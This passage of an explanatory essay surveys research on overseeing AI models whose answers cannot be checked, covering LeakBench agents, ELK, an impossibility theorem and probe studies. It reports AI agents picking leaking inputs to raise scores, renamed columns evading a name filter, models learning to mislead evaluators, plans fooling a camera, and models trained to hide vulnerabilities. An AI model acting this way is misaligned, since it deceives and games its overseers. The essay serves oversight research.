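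That conclusion depends on whether the list contains the right phrases. Two lawyers who independently judged a sample of 30 phrases agreed on 73% of them, and the language model's choices matched one lawyer's on 67% and the other's on 53%. The list includes "unauthorised deduction from", which sounds like a type of claim rather than a result. If people often win such claims, the phrase is a legitimate clue that a lawyer would have before the hearing.

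The list could also have missed leaks. A judge may describe the facts that support the decision in more detail than other facts, and removing a few phrases would not change which facts the summary includes. The model's score of 0.616 could therefore still depend partly on hindsight.

A better test would use documents filed before the decision, but researchers can rarely get them for British tribunals. In an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights, models did worse with such documents. An artefact may not explain all of that drop, because early documents can lack facts that emerged later and influenced the decision.

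### Agents that choose their own inputs

In the tribunal study, researchers chose what information the models received, but AI agents can now choose the inputs themselves when they build a predictive model. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would choose inputs that a hospital wouldn't have at the time of prediction.

The agents examined synthetic hospital records by writing and running code, then designed a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. The records included the length of the stay, procedures done during it and complications that began after admission. These all help predict death, but none is available when the patient arrives. The researchers ran each agent ten times with each set of instructions and counted the runs in which it chose at least one leaking input.

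| Language model | Maximise AUROC, with no time limit stated | Predict at admission | Also warned of an audit for leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (August 2026) | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4o (August 2026) | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (September 2026) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not tested |

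When the instructions set no time limit, the agents broke no rule by choosing the leaking inputs, which did improve the score. A simple program with no language model, which repeatedly adds the input that raises the AUROC most, also selected every leaking input in all ten runs. Some agents may avoid leaking inputs without being told to, since Claude Fable 5.1 chose none in a separate chat test, with or without the time limit.

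The newer models followed the instruction to predict at admission, while the older ones often ignored it. However, ten runs without a leak are still compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 30%. The researchers also caution that the difference may come partly from the test software, which they changed between the two months. They no longer have the full logs of the August runs.

An overseer who looks only at the AUROC might miss the leaks. When Bao and colleagues used real records from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV, leaking inputs raised the AUROC by only 0.07. The same inputs added 0.38 to a measure that gives more weight to how many flagged patients are real cases. The simple program still chose those inputs when it was set to maximise that measure instead.

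### Trace every input to its sources

Agents often create new inputs by combining old ones, so checking the original columns is not enough. LeakBench therefore uses a provenance rule, under which a derived input is available only if all its sources are. If *A* is 1 for information available at the moment of prediction and 0 for anything later, the rule is

$$A_{\text{derived}}=\min_j A_{\text{source},\,j}$$

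Suppose an agent combines a patient's age with the number of procedures during the stay and names the result "frailty score". Age has a value of 1 and the number of procedures has 0, so the score gets 0 and the check rejects it. The check also rejects any derived input whose sources the agent has not declared. In an early run, it caught a Claude model that had built a leaking variable into a set of counts.

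A filter that looks for suspicious column names is much easier to evade than the provenance check. When Bao and colleagues renamed the leaking columns, for example from "length of stay" to "severity_index", a list of forbidden names went from catching the leak in all ten runs to catching it in none. The provenance check caught it every time, because renaming a column does not change when its information became available.

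Clear names may still help an agent avoid mistakes. In a small test without a time limit, an agent using a local model chose leaking inputs in three of five runs with the original names and in all five usable runs with meaningless or misleading names.

Once the provenance check had identified the leaking inputs, an ordinary program could delete them and refit the model. The researchers also sent the check's findings back to the August agents, which then removed the leaks in all ten runs for each model. But they acknowledge that the simple program was enough for this task.

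Their main caveat is that independent experts have not yet assessed LeakBench's rules. The researchers themselves decided when each input in the real hospital data became available, and an error there would carry through to every derived input. The check also relies on the sources an agent declares, so a false declaration could hide a leak. It does not cover leaks that arise while the agent's code prepares the data. Like any check of timing, it would also accept a doctor's test order placed before the prediction.

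An overseer can rely less on what an agent declares about its inputs by controlling which data the agent can access. If the agent receives only the outcome and a copy of each record as it was at the time of prediction, it cannot build an input from the length of the stay, whatever name or source it gives for that input.

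## Oversee a model when nobody can check the answer

For some questions, no later event, such as a recorded death or the outcome of a forecast, will reveal the answer. A regulator might give an AI hundreds of pages of a company's records and ask which laws the company has broken, or a software firm might ask whether a million lines of code are safe to run. If the AI understands the material better than anyone who could check it, its overseers may never find out whether it was right.

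Developers can still train a model on such questions by having people judge its answers. The judgments become the labels, and the people who make them become part of the data-generating process. The model then learns to predict which answers its evaluators will accept.

Agreement between evaluators doesn't show that they are right. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task that language models do far better than people. The labels from five human annotators were perfectly consistent, but only 60% were correct on the test questions.

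Researchers dispute whether ordinary training teaches models to exploit such errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models with rewards designed to imitate human approval. People had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long text. The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 47% before training to 65% to 70% afterwards, depending on the version.

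But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original study's code and found major bugs that could explain much of this. When they fixed one experiment and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose above 70% with no sign of the effect. The original study is therefore weak evidence, but the incentive to mislead remains, because a wrong answer that convinces the evaluator earns as much reward as a right one.

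### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK; Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the general problem of training an AI to report what it knows about things its overseers cannot observe.

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans whose videos they will rate highly. People can't follow many of the plans because they are too complicated, so they judge only the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or puts a false picture in front of the camera, gets a good rating.

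To predict the false picture, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, and would hope it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

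Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The "direct translator" translates what the predictor represents into human terms. The "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contain no such cases because nobody could have labelled them correctly. If a few are included with the wrong label, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores higher than the direct translator.

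More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend them, but they warn that a capable enough AI might find plans that fool all the cameras. They consider it dangerous to depend on staying ahead of a system that searches for such plans.

### Predicting the doctor and simulating the judge

A clinical model that learns from test orders resembles the human simulator. Both predict a person's opinion instead of what the opinion is about, and both fail on the cases that person would miss. In the invented hospital, the 20 ill patients whom no doctor tested correspond to the plans that fool the camera.

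The two cases differ in several ways, most of which make the overseer's job harder. The clinical model relies on a trace of the doctor's suspicion, such as an order, which an overseer can delete or test for how well it predicts alone. The human simulator can work without any trace of what people thought about the case, because it has learned how they reason and can apply that reasoning to the same video they would see.

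The remedy also differs. A clinical model that copies doctors may have learned nothing more about the disease, so better measurements could help. In the vault example, the AI already has the information, and the difficulty is getting the AI to report it.

The vault's AI also searches for plans that look good. Suppose one plan in 1,000 would fool the camera. People would then judge 99.9% of a random sample of plans correctly. But if the AI considers 10,000 plans, about ten of them would fool the camera, and if a faked picture looks the most reassuring, the AI will choose one of those ten. A clinical model that only ranks patients doesn't search in this way for cases its doctors would misjudge.

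### The impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem mathematically. Its main example is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports give the temperature, rainfall and wind speed but don't mention sunshine. The developers see the same reports, so they can check an answer about temperature but have to infer whether the sun was shining.

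The theorem depends on a few definitions.

- A variable is latent for someone who cannot observe it directly, as sunshine is for the developers. Their feedback can depend on what they infer about it, but not on its actual value.
- An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the value that the AI itself considers most probable. A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman gives an honest decision that isn't truthful.
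- A training strategy consists of the reward, the choice of training data and the algorithm that adjusts the AI.
- An AI is robustly capable under a set of conditions if it earns the highest possible expected reward in all of them.
- A training strategy is indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it could produce either.

In symbols, if *o* is what the AI observes, the answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest when

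$$\Pr_A(Y=y\mid o)\;\ge\;\Pr_A(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every possible value }\hat y$$

where Pr<sub>A</sub> is the probability according to the AI's own model of the world.

Suppose the developers assume that warm, dry days are sunny. The AI knows from its earlier training that at one coastal station, warm, dry days without wind are usually foggy. (The station is invented.)

| Weather report | Was it sunny? | Developers' judgment | Honest AI | Simulator |
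|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: warm, dry, windy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: cold, wet, windy | No | No | No | No |
| Later: warm, dry, still | No | Yes | No | Yes |

In one of two results, Friedl and colleagues prove that if evaluators make mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable AI is a simulator. If five of 100 training reports came from still days and the developers marked them all as sunny, an honest AI would earn 95 points and a simulator 100. Random mistakes do less harm. If the developers instead pressed the wrong button on five unpredictable occasions, no AI could anticipate the mistakes, so honest answers would still earn the most.

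The other result, the impossibility theorem, applies even to evaluators who make no mistakes in training. If they would make a mistake under other conditions, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable AIs may produce a simulator instead of an honest AI.

The proof compares two goals an AI could have learned. Let *D* be the AI's answer, *E* the evaluator's opinion and *y*\* the most probable value of *Y* given what the AI observes.

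$$U=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }D=y^{*}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \tilde U=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }D=E\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, *E* equals *y*\*, so the same answers maximise both. An AI that pursues *Ũ* therefore gets a perfect score throughout training, and an indifferent strategy gives no grounds for rejecting it. When the evaluator is wrong, *E* and *y*\* differ, and that AI gives the evaluator's answer. The toy network had the same problem, because it could have learned either shape or position from its pictures of stars and moons, but researchers could move the shapes to see which it had learned.

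The paper's title is stronger than its theorem, which establishes only that training may produce a simulator and gives no probability. Training might favour the honest AI for reasons unrelated to reward. For instance, translating what the predictor already represents could be simpler than modelling a person's reasoning. The definition of indifference depends on what the developers know, so the theorem limits how sure they can be of getting an honest AI without ruling out that they will get one.

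The theorem covers feedback that depends only on the AI's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that feedback based on its internal workings might avoid the problem, but they propose no such method. They also assume that the AI and the developers describe the world using the same variables. If an advanced AI had no concept that matched "sunshine", it would be unclear what would count as an honest answer.

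### Which of the earlier checks still work

The table lists what each of the earlier checks needs and what remains of it when nobody will ever know the answer.

| Check | What it needs | Use when the answer stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the model with experts | Correct answers | Can show that the two had different information, but not which was right |
| Ask who made the label, and on what grounds | Knowledge of how the evaluators work | Works as before |
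| Trace when and where each input arose | Records of times and sources | Works as before |
| Predict from traces of the process alone | The evaluators' verdicts | Can show that superficial features win approval |
| Score the model before experts act | A later outcome | None |
| Match cases, or test at another hospital | A change of setting and correct answers | Only by changing the evaluators |
| Edit or swap part of the input | Usually a named suspect | Works if the overseer only needs to see whether the answer changes |
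| Inspect the model | Access to its internals, usually with a named suspect | Possible, but harder to validate |
| Use sealed data and negative controls | Later outcomes | None |
| Teach the signal to experts | An outcome, such as won chess games | Measures only agreement with the model |

When nobody can check a model's answers, checks of its inputs and labels can still reveal a flaw, but they can't establish that the answers are right. For example, if a forecasting question never resolves, its answer can't leak into a backtest, but nobody can score the forecast.

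The process-only baseline needs different traces here. An overseer could train a small model to predict the evaluators' verdicts from only an answer's length, its layout and how confident it sounds. If the small model predicted them well, a model could win approval without being right. If it predicted them poorly, that would not show that the main model had learned the target, because the main model could still be simulating the evaluators' reasoning about the content.

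Developers could train two copies of the model on the same questions, each with evaluators from a different background, instead of moving the model to another hospital. If the copies disagree, at least one is wrong, possibly because it has learned its evaluators' habits. The copies could also agree and both be wrong, if the two groups of evaluators share a blind spot.

Editing the input is more promising, because researchers can see whether the answer changes without knowing which answer is correct. They might add a line saying that the evaluator favours one answer. If the model switches to that answer, they have found a shortcut. Swapping the letters on a chest X-ray works the same way.

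A stricter version changes only what the evaluator cannot see. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss two worlds with identical camera pictures, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. A human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds, while a direct translator gives different answers.

This test requires someone who knows the secret. Researchers can plant a flaw in a program, show the evaluators only what they would normally see and ask the model about the flaw. *Split Personality Training* (2026) applies the same principle to training. Its data come from a process with access to the hidden instructions that produced each response. If an outside reviewer could write the same data from the response alone, the model's easiest strategy would be to simulate that reviewer.

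People can plant only secrets they understand. A model might report all of these and still go along with the evaluator's view on flaws that nobody could have invented. Researchers therefore also need models that actually hide things. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained models to withhold software vulnerabilities they had found if the overseer seemed unaware of them.

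### Look for the truth inside the model

An overseer with access to a model's internals could try to read what the model represents as true instead of relying on its answers. This is difficult because the overseer would have to train a probe for truth without knowing which statements are true.

Contrast-consistent search needs no labelled answers. Researchers present each statement twice, once followed by "Yes, this is true" and once by "No". They then look for a direction in the model's internal activations along which the two versions get confident and opposite scores, since exactly one of them should be true. Another approach is to train a probe on these activations using easy statements, such as comparisons of two numbers, and then apply it to hard ones.

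*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested these and related methods on harder data. In one experiment, the methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem. When the researchers added a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than two.

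A likely reason is that agreement with the character reverses between "yes" and "no" just as truth does, so a probe that finds the direction for agreement satisfies the logic equally well. When the researchers asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

Probes for rare dangers did badly too. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless computer commands, no method trained on the full set detected malicious commands with an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on easy number comparisons reached 0.87 with a large language model but only 0.67 with a smaller one.

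Combining methods helped in some cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues could measure the failures only because they had the right answers. They warn that in real use, where those answers are missing, a probe could fail without anyone noticing. None of their tests involved a model that was trying to hide something.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert can answer a question, but several can each rule out some answers. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgments.

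1. Write each question with *K* possible answers, each in a different specialist's field.
2. Choose one specialist at random and ask only whether the answer lies in that field.
3. If the specialist says yes, the question has a known answer. If not, it has one answer ruled out.
4. Among the questions with a ruled-out answer, find the share *q* on which the model avoided it.

The estimated accuracy is then

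$$\hat A=(K-1)\,q-(K-2)$$

Each question has four options, three of them wrong. If specialists rule out one wrong option at random, they catch about a third of the model's errors. So if they catch the model on 10% of questions, it is wrong on about 30%, and the formula gives its accuracy as 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

These judgments carry less information than full answers. An overseer needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many judgments as full answers to get an equally precise estimate, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the model's accuracy. That is about four times as many for a model that is 70% accurate with four options, and 71 times as many for one that is 20% accurate with 16. The table shows how well the method worked, with the average standard deviation in brackets.

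| Task | Accuracy from known answers | Accuracy from ruled-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing questions | 92.9% (1.5) | 92.7% (2.7) |
| Sorting medical abstracts by disease | 70.4% (1.0) | 68.8% (1.1) |
| Sorting company reports into 16 industries | 19.4% (7.1) | 10.8% (16.5) |

Yin and colleagues used no specialists but generated the ruled-out answers from the known correct ones, so no correct answer was ever ruled out. Real experts would sometimes rule out a correct answer, and a model that gave that answer would be marked wrong. Suppose specialists wrongly reject one in five of the cases that belong to their field. With four options, and if the model's errors are unrelated to theirs, a model that is 90% accurate would appear to be 74% accurate.

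The method therefore suits questions that are too broad for any one person, as long as each specialist is reliable in their own field. It doesn't help when the model has found something that even the cardiologist missed. It also requires a fixed list of answers, although Yin and colleagues point out that some open questions can be put in this form. For example, engineers looking for the cause of a fault can each say whether it lies in their part of the product.

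### Train strong models with weak supervisors

An older line of research asks whether a model can learn the right answers from a supervisor who often gets them wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small language model stand in for the human. They trained GPT-4 on the small model's answers and measured how much of the gap it closed:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{trained on weak answers}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{trained on correct answers}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

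A model that only imitated its supervisor would score 0. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers. Results were poor when the task was to predict which chatbot responses people prefer.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their experiment was easier than the real problem. GPT-4 may not have been good at imitating a small model's mistakes, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes. GPT-4 had also read a great deal of human text containing correct answers to tasks like these, and no such text exists for things that no human knows.

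The gap has since nearly closed on some tasks. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a filter to predict, from the weak model's internal activity, which of its answers are right, and trains the strong model only on those. On general knowledge, maths and chess puzzles, the strong model did about as well as it did when trained on correct answers. These tasks all have answer keys, and to be useful when nobody can check the answer, the filter would need to recognise errors just as well on questions without one.

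In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried telling a model how its evaluator errs. Each training example includes a description of the evaluator, and when the model is in use, developers describe an ideal evaluator instead. In a test with one-digit sums, the researchers deliberately rewarded models for agreeing with users' wrong answers. An ordinarily trained model accepted 48% of the wrong answers, while models trained with the descriptions accepted 22% on average, although three of the nine training runs failed. In a second test, on politically slanted articles, the descriptions raised a score for even-handedness from 50% to 65%, still below the 82% that the original model scored before any slanted training.

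This method, too, requires developers to have identified the evaluator's error, because they must describe it. The ideal evaluator never appears in training, and a model given a description of one could produce what people would expect an ideal evaluator to approve.

Other proposals try to make the evaluators more accurate. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a human or AI judge. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments have found that judges are more accurate in debates than with a single adviser model that argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) objects that debate assumes one of the two models is truthful, which the overseer doesn't know.

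Disagreement between models can also flag errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that on a broad knowledge test, a model of the same size from another developer was as useful a checker as a much stronger one. A stronger checker did help on open-ended factual questions. But if both models have learned to simulate similar evaluators, they will agree on the same mistakes.

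Most of this work is still confined to experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, unlike in medicine, an overseer can verify a model's answer without understanding it. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It examines the proof, not the model's record on past cases, so the check is reliable even if the model learned from biased data, picked up the habits of textbook authors or was trained to please its evaluators.

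People still have to judge the statement being proved. Suppose a firm asks for a proof that a program sorts lists, and defines "sorts" as "returns a list in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets that definition. This is the same problem of label and target, but much smaller, because a person can often read and correct a short statement even when the proof runs to millions of lines.

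Few of the questions in this section can be stated in a form that a proof could settle. A proof that the vault's software never opens the door without two keys would have to assume that the locks work as described, and it would not show that the stone on the pedestal is still a diamond.
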